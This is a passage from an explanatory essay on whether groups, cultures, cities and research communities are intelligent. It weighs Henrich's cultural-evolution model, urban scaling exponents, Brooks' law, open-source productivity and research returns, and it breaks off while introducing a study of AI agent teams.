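I think their better answer is that a market can be efficient without having consistent tastes. At either set of prices, Clara and David can't both gain by swapping fruit. Sunder also reports that in economies with several goods, even random traders almost always end up where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The theorem is a good reason not to treat the economy as a single person, which matters for the question of group agency. It is a much weaker objection to Hayek, who never said that the economy has tastes of its own.

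### GDP as a score

An economy could be scored by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP has a true zero, and statisticians already publish it. The score should at least be GDP per person, because two identical countries that merged would double their GDP without getting any better at solving problems.

Even that measures many other things. Economists often approximate output as

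Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where K is capital (machines, buildings and roads), L is the amount of work done, and A is how productively the economy uses them. Imagine two countries with equal populations and the same A. The second has some advantages, with invented figures:

| Advantage of the second country | Effect on its GDP |
|---|---|
| Three times as much capital | +44% |
| 20% more hours worked | +13% |
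| Healthier workers, who get 10% more done per hour | +7% |
| Oil exports, added on top | +15% |
| All four together | +100% |

The second country is twice as rich, although by assumption it uses its capital and labour no more cleverly than the first.

You could use A as the score instead. But economists can't observe A directly. They calculate it as whatever is left after accounting for everything else, which is why Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. A includes inventions copied from abroad, the quality of the courts, and mistakes in measuring capital. It may also leave out some of what markets contribute, because if markets lead people to build the right machines, part of that contribution is in K.

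Because statisticians calculate GDP from prices, it also leaves out what prices leave out, such as unpaid care and the harm done by smoke. Yet it includes the cost of treating people made ill by the smoke.

A change of rules within one country is more informative, because the land and the people stay the same. From the late 1970s, China let farming households work their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota, instead of farming in collective teams. Crop output rose by about 42% between 1978 and 1984. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that the change of system accounted for nearly half of that rise, after allowing for prices, fertiliser, labour and other inputs. Hayek would have expected something like this, since the people who knew each field now decided what to do with it. But they also had a reason to work harder, and Lin's estimate doesn't separate the two effects.

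## Is a culture intelligent?

Much of the know-how behind the goods a market distributes is older than anyone using it, and its users often can't explain why it works. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna use the term "collective brain" for a population whose members accumulate know-how by learning from one another. People copy whoever seems successful, and new variants come from small improvements, lucky mistakes and combinations of old ideas. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, innovations emerge from the whole population, "requiring a specific innovator no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron".

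Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but some cyanide would remain. The damage it does to nerves and thyroid can take years to appear, so a woman who skipped the slow steps would save hours every day and notice nothing wrong.

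The women who follow the customary technique for preparing manioc avoid cyanide poisoning without knowing any chemistry. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, they didn't take the technique, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent. Nobody recorded how the technique arose, though, so we can only infer that it built up through copying and luck rather than coming from one unusually observant cook.

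### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when a skill improves through copying and when it degrades. In his model, N people learn a skill, such as making bone tools, by trying to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy is worse than the original by α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. But people make different mistakes, and β measures how widely the results spread. A few learners surpass the person they copied, through a lucky error or an experiment that works. The next generation then copies the best of them.

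Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term always pulls skill down and the second pulls it up. They cancel out at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A population needs about 616 learners to keep the skill if α/β is 7, and about 1,674 if it is 8. The table shows the change per generation, in units of β, for three skills.

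| Learners | Easy skill (α/β = 5) | Hard skill (α/β = 7) | Very hard skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | +9.4 | +7.4 | +6.4 |

If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it slowly loses the very hard skill while still getting better at the other two, even though its members are as clever as before.

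Extra people help only by raising the skill of the best learner, so the gain grows only with the logarithm of the population size, N. Far out in the tail of a Gumbel curve, a skill level higher by β is about 2.7 times as rare, so finding someone that good takes about 2.7 times as many people. Doubling the population adds 0.69β to the gain per generation, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

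That small advantage recurs in every generation, so it could add up to a large lead. But techniques usually get harder to copy as they get more elaborate, which raises α until the improvement stops. It stops when α/β reaches 0.577 + ln N, which is about 7.5 for a thousand learners and 14.4 for a million. A thousand times as many people can therefore sustain skills about twice as hard to copy.

Differences between people's copying mistakes help a culture's skills improve, because without them nobody would surpass the person they copied. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies a similar model of social learning to AI, which can make copying more accurate but also more uniform. In that model, skills accumulate less the more AI reduces variation. Henrich's formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. With 1,000 learners, a typical loss (α) of 7 and a spread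 (β) of 1, skill improves by about 0.5 per generation. If a tool cuts the loss by 10% and the spread by 30%, skill instead declines by about 1.1 per generation.

The logarithm doesn't hold in every model of culture. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a model in which people also combine existing inventions into new ones. In that model, a small change in population has a disproportionate effect on the number of inventions. The economist Michael Kremer's model of world population and technology also gives large populations a bigger advantage than Henrich's does.

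### Do people copy the best?

Critics object that real learners rarely find and copy the single most skilled person. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, simulated other ways of learning and found that population size has no effect on skill if everybody copies the most common behaviour. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, add that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size also has no effect if learners copy only their parents.

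Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people usually learn in two stages, starting with their parents as children and then switching to someone better if they meet one. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters.

Henrich's mathematics supports the reply, because his model requires some people, but not everyone, to seek out experts. In his 2004 paper, if people copy the best only part of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. That version assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If copying parents loses as much skill as copying the best, the learners who do copy the best still act as a smaller population of their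 own, and the critical population is at most N* divided by their share of all learners. If half of the learners copy the best, it rises from 616 to at most about 1,230.

### What Tasmania lost

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians. Henrich estimates that each skill had 800 to 1,000 learners, leaving out children and the oldest adults and assuming that men and women had different crafts.

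The Tasmanians' toolkit consisted of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones had vanished across the island by 3,800 years ago, although fish may once have supplied a fifth of the meat. Stone tools improved a little during the same period, as the model predicts for easier skills.

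The cold climate is a poor explanation. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in similar or harsher conditions, but had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen and colleagues dispute the losses themselves. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. This is a serious problem for the model, in which the hardest skills should disappear first. Even the fishing is in doubt, because the fish bones may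 have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, but Henrich notes that seal bones continue in the record after the fish bones stop.

He also argues that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never developed nets or fish-hooks. That is a fair question about small populations, but a tool that people never had can't show that they forgot how to make it. In their reply to Vaesen, Henrich and colleagues leave most of the Tasmanian dispute for a separate paper, adding only that bone tools should be judged as part of a larger package. That makes sense if people used the tools to sew warm clothing. Tasmania fits the idea that isolation limits a toolkit, but it is weak evidence for Henrich's mechanism because it is a single island with only one fairly certain loss.

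### Pacific islands and hunter-gatherers

Comparing many populations is more informative. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts of each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a baited crab trap with a lever counted as sixteen.

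Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, Tonga had 17,500 people and 55, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Hawaii thus had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many kinds of tool. The pattern is loose, since Yap had more than twice as many kinds of tool as the Trobriand Islands with little more than half the people. Better tools could also have increased the population, because better fishing gear can feed more people.

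Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported population size. Most of the others supported risk. An Arctic hunter who loses a seal may go hungry, so an elaborate harpoon is worth making, whereas someone gathering fruit in the tropics can manage with simpler equipment. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, rejects the population explanation for Tasmania, Arctic hunters and even the Pacific islands. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that Henrich's model needs implausibly skilled individuals, and that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour risk.

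The pattern looks different for farmers than for hunter-gatherers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a comparison of 40 small societies, population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts, while risk explained no additional variation. But larger societies also tend to have specialists such as blacksmiths, who can make complicated things because they practise all day. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies they identify controlled for the presence of specialists.

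Henrich and colleagues answer that the failed tests measured the wrong population. In the model, the number of people who share know-how matters, not the census count of a single tribe. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate cultures, although they intermarried and held rituals together. The population figures were also poor. The source used in most of the negative studies gave the North Foothills Yokuts of California 360 people, while two other sources gave 3,900.

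These are good reasons not to count the failed tests as refutations. But the same objection weakens some of the positive results, because farming villages on a continent also trade and intermarry. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that more exchange between groups either raises the effective population or leaves it unchanged, depending on the definition. Unless researchers measure contact in advance, they can explain away almost any result. The Pacific correlation deserves more weight than the others because the sea limits contact between islands, but it rests on only ten societies.

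### Copying in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide who learns from whom. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students in France into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes how the students watched a demonstration of how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew their own in a computer game over 15 rounds. The net was harder to make but earned more. Larger groups found more improvements and lost less knowledge, while small groups often gave up the net and made only the arrowhead.

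Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. How you score a group matters a great deal here, because the best of sixteen arrowheads will usually beat the best of two even if nobody copies anybody, as on any disjunctive task.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2013), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues let each new "generation" of participants learn from either one or five members of the previous one. In the first experiment, beginners had to recreate a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, performance kept improving with five teachers but didn't improve with one. The second experiment started with trained experts in tying climbing knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with one teacher. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone with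 five teachers did better than everyone with one.

A paper-plane experiment had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. Planes improved about as much when people practised alone as when they saw one earlier plane. The researchers suspect that several planes were too much to remember, so people copied less selectively. A paper plane is also easy to improve by trial and error, whereas most beginners won't rediscover a climbing knot. More teachers seem to help most when a skill is hard to work out alone and the learner can tell which teacher is best.

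Laboratory groups are too small to test for critical populations in the hundreds, but experiments with them show that the basic mechanism can work, including the loss of skills that some members had already mastered.

### A better wheel without a better theory

The manioc story also assumes that a technique can improve without anyone understanding it better. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Their participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the centre. Moving the weights closer to the axle speeds the wheel up by making it easier to turn, and arranging them unevenly can give it a push at the start.

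Each chain had five people, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Everyone also took a test in which they judged which wheel in a pair would roll faster. The wheels became much faster along the chain, but the fifth person understood them no better than the first.

In a second version, people could also write down a theory for their successor, but understanding still didn't improve overall. Most theories covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited such a theory understood that factor better but the other worse, because they experimented less with the other. So a partly right explanation can make people search less widely.

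The experiment shows that understanding isn't necessary when feedback is quick and clear. Manioc is a harder case because the benefit of careful washing appears only years later, so a cook can't tell soon after a meal which of two recipes is better. Copying the whole routine of healthy, respected families might preserve the right steps, but it would be slow and would also keep useless ones.

People also use what they already know to guide their search. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants combined objects to make new ones. Those who couldn't use their everyday knowledge of what the objects were for did no better than chance, even when they could copy others. This is compatible with the wheel experiment, in which people didn't need to understand the physics but had little to search through, since there were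 only four weights to move and the result was instant. An inventor facing millions of possible combinations needs some idea of which ones are worth trying.

### Intelligence, or a search like evolution?

Natural selection produced the eye without any understanding of optics, and few people would call natural selection intelligent. A culture that improves its tools by copying the most successful variant works in much the same way. If that process counts as a mind, then evolution seems to count as one too.

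You could accept that conclusion. Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on what an agent achieves, so a slow, blind search could score well. But the measure requires a goal, and nobody sets one for a culture. We call manioc processing a solution because it keeps people healthy, but any culture looks clever if we count only the customs that turned out to be useful. European doctors also bled their patients for some two thousand years, and young doctors copied the practice from the most respected physicians.

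Speed and transfer are better tests. Someone who understands why washing and waiting remove cyanide from manioc can apply the method to another poisonous plant, or find out within a day whether a shortcut is safe. A culture that has only the recipe can do neither, and people can adopt the plant without the recipe, as happened with manioc in Africa. Such a culture can outperform any individual on a problem its ancestors worked on for centuries, but it may do no better than its cleverest member on a new problem that has to be solved in a week.

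The comparison with evolution leaves out the fact that people in a culture think. They choose whom to copy, guess at causes and sometimes run experiments on purpose. In societies with laboratories and journals, some of the accumulated knowledge consists of explanations, which carry over to new problems. A culture's intelligence therefore seems better treated as a matter of degree, depending on how much of its search people guide by understanding. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* adds that some knowledge exists only in the collective, not in any one member, which is true of explanations as well as recipes. François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further and holds that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, not in brains.

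### The Flynn effect

An individual's IQ score depends on their culture, which makes it harder to compare the culture with the individual. Raw scores rose by about three IQ points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, and this rise was far too fast for genetic change to explain.

The gains were largest where psychologists least expected them. The average score of young Dutch men called up for military service rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a test similar to Raven's wordless puzzles, which many researchers had thought culture hardly affected. On the main American test for children, scores for arithmetic and vocabulary barely rose in the second half of the twentieth century, while scores for saying what two things have in common rose by more than 20 points.

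James Flynn, the political scientist after whom the effect is named, explained this with the test question "What do dogs and rabbits have in common?" The best answer is that both are mammals. He thought somebody in 1900 would more likely have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and more useful to a farmer. Schools and office work then taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about patterns with no practical purpose. In a 2018 analysis of data on more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points.

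Scores can also fall, as they have among Norwegian men born after about 1975. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that the decline also appears between brothers, so differences between families can't explain it. This points to a change in schooling, the media or some other part of the environment.

Henrich and Muthukrishna take the long rise in IQ scores as evidence that a collective brain makes its members smarter, because people inherit ways of thinking as well as tools. That is plausible, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Projected back to 1900, it would give the average person an IQ of about 70 by today's norms, a score that now suggests an intellectual disability. Flynn concluded that people then had applied their minds to different problems, not that most of them were disabled. An IQ score thus partly measures how well someone's culture has prepared them for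 the kind of problem on the test, so when a culture outscores an individual, part of the individual's score also comes from a culture.

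## Do more minds produce more than proportionally?

Twice as many people can't be "more than twice as intelligent" on an IQ scale, because the scale has no zero. They can produce more than twice as many patents, though, or more than twice as much computer code. To find out whether they do, researchers usually fit the formula

output = a · N^β

to data on groups of different sizes. N is the number of people, a is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1, output grows in proportion to the group. If β is above 1, growth is superlinear, and the average member of a larger group produces more. With β = 1.27, doubling the group multiplies its output by 2^1.27, or 2.41, so output per person rises by about 21%.

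When a crowd answers an IQ test by vote, adding more people soon stops raising the crowd's score, but the test has a fixed number of puzzles. Cities, software projects and research fields have no such limit on what they can produce.

### Patents and wages in cities

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues fitted the formula to cities in the United States, China and Europe. They treated each city as one labour market, meaning the centre plus the surrounding places that many people commute from.

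| What they counted | Exponent | Doubling the population multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 2.41 |
| GDP, European Union | 1.26 | 2.39 |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 2.23 |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 2.17 |
| Homes, US | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.78 |

Bettencourt and colleagues think the exponents above 1 all arise because people in larger cities have more contact with each other. But crime also rises more than proportionally with city size, so a high exponent is not by itself a sign of intelligence.

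The patent figure is also less impressive when compared with the number of inventors. The exponent for inventors is 1.25, almost the same as for patents, so patents per inventor hardly change with city size. Private research employment grows faster than patents, with an exponent of 1.34. A city ten times as large therefore has about 19 times as many patents but about 22 times as many private research staff. Large American cities seem to produce more patents per resident mainly because more of their residents are inventors.

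### Borders and statistical fit

The exponents can depend on where a city's borders are drawn. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew the borders of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways, by changing how densely populated an area had to be, and how many of its workers had to commute to the centre, to count as part of a city. Total income was proportional to population whichever borders they used. The patent exponent varied with the borders and the minimum city size. It was above 1 when they included every city of at least 10,000 people, but they couldn't distinguish it from 1 when the minimum was 50,000.

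Some British cities with more than 180,000 people had no patents in over a decade, while some places with fewer than 2,000 people had at least one. Places with universities and technology companies, such as Cambridge and Guildford, had the most patents for their size.

The estimated exponent also depends on the statistical method. Researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of population and output. This assumes that cities scatter equally widely around the line at every size, and it leaves out cities with no patents, because zero has no logarithm. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) fitted 15 data sets using five models with different assumptions about the scatter. For American GDP, all five gave exponents between 1.11 and 1.14. For British patents, four of the five favoured simple proportionality. For AIDS cases in Brazilian municipalities,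 the exponent ranged from 0.61 to 1.13, so the same data could show either falling or rising returns.

*Tomography of scaling* (2019) argues that proportionality is the better explanation for many indicators, because it doesn't depend on how city borders are drawn. That seems right for Britain, but American GDP is a clear exception. Even there, size may not be the cause. According to *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), a city's reliance on specialist industries predicts its output per person better than its population does.

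### Able people move to large cities

The exponent could also be high because large cities attract people who would have earned well anywhere. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) measured this with Swedish population registers. Sweden's army tested its conscripts' cognitive ability, and those living in the four largest labour markets had scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than the rest, or about 8 IQ points.

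Men's total wages had an exponent of 1.082. Of the 0.082 above proportionality, 0.035 came from a larger share of men having jobs and 0.047 from higher pay. When the researchers compared men with similar education, experience, ability scores and types of job, 0.028 remained. They treat this as a minimum for the effect of living among more people.

To estimate the maximum effect, the researchers followed men who moved to larger labour markets and estimated what they would have earned at home. Men who moved to Stockholm earned about 30% more than their estimated home earnings after one year and 37% more after ten. Across all the moves compared, pay rose in proportion to labour-market size raised to the power of 0.050.

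Contact with more people therefore explains between 34% and 61% of the superlinear part. Doubling the size of a labour market raises pay by only about 2% to 3.5% through contact. The higher figure may still be too high, because people often move to take an unusually good job.

Chance may also explain a little of the rise in average wages with city size. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) notes that this rise can occur for purely statistical reasons, because wages are so unequal. A small town often has no very high earners, while a large city nearly always has some, who raise its average.

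### What happens when one city grows

All these exponents compare different cities, but people often use them to predict what will happen as a city grows. Bettencourt and colleagues did so themselves when they put a superlinear exponent into an equation for urban growth and found that the population would become infinite in a finite time. Since resources would run out first, they concluded that cities need major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid stagnation or collapse.

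Comparing cities of different sizes doesn't reliably show how one city's output would change as it grew. In an invented example, a town of 100,000 people produces $30,000 per person, and a city of a million produces $39,500 per person because several large companies have their headquarters there. Comparing their total outputs gives an exponent of 1.12. But doubling the town's population wouldn't bring it any headquarters, and the output of each place could still grow exactly in proportion to its own population.

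In *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) found large differences of this sort in real data. As individual cities grew, their built-up area generally grew in proportion to their population. But a comparison of 19 cities at any one date gave exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, which would suggest that cities get denser as they grow.

For wages the difference was in the same direction but much larger. The exponent across American cities was 1.13 in 2006 and had changed little since 1969, while the average exponent within a city over time was between 4 and 5. The within-city figure includes wage growth from inflation and national economic growth, so it isn't evidence of an enormous benefit of size. If a city's population grows by 1% a year and its total wages by 5%, mostly for those reasons, its exponent is about 5.

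Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, followed wages per person in 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012. Growth more than proportional to population was robust only in the dominant cities. A government therefore can't count on getting more inventions by making a medium-sized city larger.

### Why larger teams lose output

The Ringelmann effect is the fall in output per person as a team grows. It is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who compared how hard men pulled alone and together. In the figures he published in 1913, each man in a team of seven contributed 56% of his individual strength, and each man in a team of eight contributed 49%. Adding the eighth man therefore did not increase the team's total pull, which equalled that of 3.9 men pulling separately.

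Some of the loss comes from poor coordination, since people don't all pull at the same moment, and some comes from lower effort. In a 1974 experiment by Alan Ingham and his colleagues, blindfolded volunteers pulled with up to about 15% less force when they wrongly believed that others were pulling behind them than when they knew they were alone.

Office work has an additional cost, which Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) after managing a large software project at IBM. A team of n people has

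n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs who may need to talk to each other. Five people have 10 such links, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it keeping up with each colleague. The team then has n · (40 − 0.5(n − 1)) hours left for the work itself. That is 355 hours for ten people, 820 for forty, and only 630 for sixty. A team of 81 would spend all its time talking.

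Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If fifty people form ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from 1,225 to 145. Newcomers also need training, and the people who know the project best have to provide it. Brooks concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which programmers call Brooks' law.

### The open-source dispute

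Open-source software is a good place to test Brooks' law, because anyone can see who wrote which part of the code. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They counted the active developers and the commits (saved sets of changes) in each five-day period of a project's history. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many active developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

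They proposed two explanations. In the first, developers stimulate each other, for example when one person's new feature contains a bug that somebody else fixes. The second needs no cooperation at all. Suppose the probability that a developer makes at least r commits is proportional to 1/r^μ, with μ below 1. A few people then do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The total grows roughly as

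c^(1/μ)

where c is the number of developers. With μ = 0.75 the exponent is 4/3, and the most productive member of a group of 100 typically makes about 22 times as many commits as the most productive member of a group of ten. In Henrich's model of culture, where extreme skill is much rarer, the best learner improves only with the logarithm of the population.

Counting only the developers who are active in each period could also produce a high exponent. In a hypothetical team of 20 developers who never influence each other, each member makes commits at random, averaging half a commit in a quiet period and one in a busy period. On average, 7.9 developers are active in a quiet period and make 10 commits in total, while 12.6 are active in a busy period and make 20. These figures give an exponent of nearly 1.5, although the team has the same 20 members throughout.

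Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found the opposite in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 active developers each, and measured how many characters of code changed each week. They counted anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member. Output per member was proportional to team size to the power of −0.86, so doubling the team raised its total output by only about 10%. The result was similar when they left out people who had made only one commit.

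Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that Scholtes and his colleagues had chosen only large projects, where coordination takes the most effort. They also objected to the use of averages when a few people do most of the work. Their 2014 paper had reported superlinear output in groups of up to a few hundred developers, but the reply limited that claim to 30 to 50 people working at the same time.

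Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, repeated both analyses on both sets of projects. The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement. 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects were superlinear under Sornette's method, and 130 of the 159 projects they could trace from Sornette's sample were sublinear under Scholtes's method.

Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only results with a p-value below 0.01, which tends to remove exponents close to zero. Scholtes and colleagues had included the start of each project, when a few people often upload code they wrote earlier, so small teams look extremely productive. With both biases corrected, Sornette's method still classified 85% of all the projects as superlinear, and Scholtes's method 37%.

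The evidence is more consistent for small teams. According to Gut and Goldman, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, 2022), a larger study, found slightly rising returns below 20 contributors and falling returns above that. Productivity was also lower where people more often had to edit someone else's code. Another study found rising returns in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, but the advantage began to shrink above ten. Those projects did best when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally.

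### Research across a whole economy

A team works on one product, but a whole economy can pursue thousands of ideas at once, and an idea is useful to people who never worked on it. Economists describe the production of ideas with the formula

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves per year, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's discoveries. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is 0.75, they produce only 1.68 times as many.

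The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, as the microscope did in biology, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. With φ = −1, doubling the level of technology halves what the same researchers add to it each year.

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population since one million BC made the most ambitious case for rising returns. In his basic model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can then use. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to the population, which corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 1 with the whole population as researchers. For most of history, better technology led mainly to more people rather than richer ones, so larger populations should have grown faster, and they did. The population grew by less than 0.1% a year in the year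 1, when it was about 170 million, and by about 2% a year in 1960, when it was 3 billion.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 there were about five people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa together, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. Density rose with the size of the region, which fits his model, but he had only a few regions to compare, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed because richer people have fewer children, so it no longer shows how fast technology is improving.

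### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured modern research more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity hasn't grown any faster. Productivity growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

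If λ is 1, their estimate for the whole economy implies that φ is about −2.1. But growth figures alone can't separate the two exponents. When technology grows at a steady rate, the formula requires that

λ · (growth rate of L) = (1 − φ) · (growth rate of A)

so the data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about 0.32. The same ratio would result if ideas were no harder to find than before (φ = 0) and λ were 0.32, because researchers duplicated much of each other's work.

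In both cases, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. The two explanations differ in how long this takes. The table assumes that productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year.

| Time after doubling the researchers | Gain if ideas get harder (λ = 1, φ = −2.1) | Gain if researchers duplicate work (λ = 0.32, φ = 0) |
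|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 14% | 5% |
| 50 years | 23% | 13% |
| Eventually | 25% | 25% |

Later estimates haven't settled the matter. In 2020 Tiago Neves Sequeira and Pedro Cunha Neves combined the published estimates of λ and got an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would produce only about 15% more ideas a year. Peter Kruse-Andersen tested models on American data from 1953 to 2014 and found more support for those with φ below 1, in which a constant number of researchers can't keep technology growing at a constant rate.

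An economy can have rising returns overall even if research has falling returns. If the population doubles, so do the numbers of workers and researchers, and every worker can use every new idea. With the ratio of 0.32, total output eventually rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. That is an exponent of about 1.32, higher than the exponent for wages in American cities. The calculation leaves out land and natural resources, which don't double with the population and would reduce the gain.

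The unit of progress also matters. Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Over those decades, density doubled roughly every two years, so it increased about a million times. Density therefore grew as roughly the fifth power of the number of researchers. You can get opposite answers about whether research is becoming less productive, depending on whether you count transistors or the researchers needed for each doubling.

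Phil Goetz made a more extreme claim in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 5*. He reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, based on his unpublished analysis of four lists of advances. The number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so total progress would not have depended on how many scientists there were. Goetz blamed organisation, because scientists can read only a small part of what others write and most new work never spreads.

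Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One commenter described research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking several perfect sheets and attaching wires at exact positions. He also doubted that science would progress as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in 1700. Goetz answered that better tools could make up for harder problems.

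Lists of great advances are weak evidence for either view. Their compilers have room for only so many entries per century, however much scientists discover, so the number of listed advances per scientist will fall as science grows. Crop yields and chip density don't have this problem, and research on them shows a much smaller decline than Goetz reported.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can run the same task with different-sized teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Each team had the same total allowance of steps as the single agent, so the experiment shows whether dividing the work helps, not what a team could do with several times the resources.

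On average the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results varied enormously by task.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
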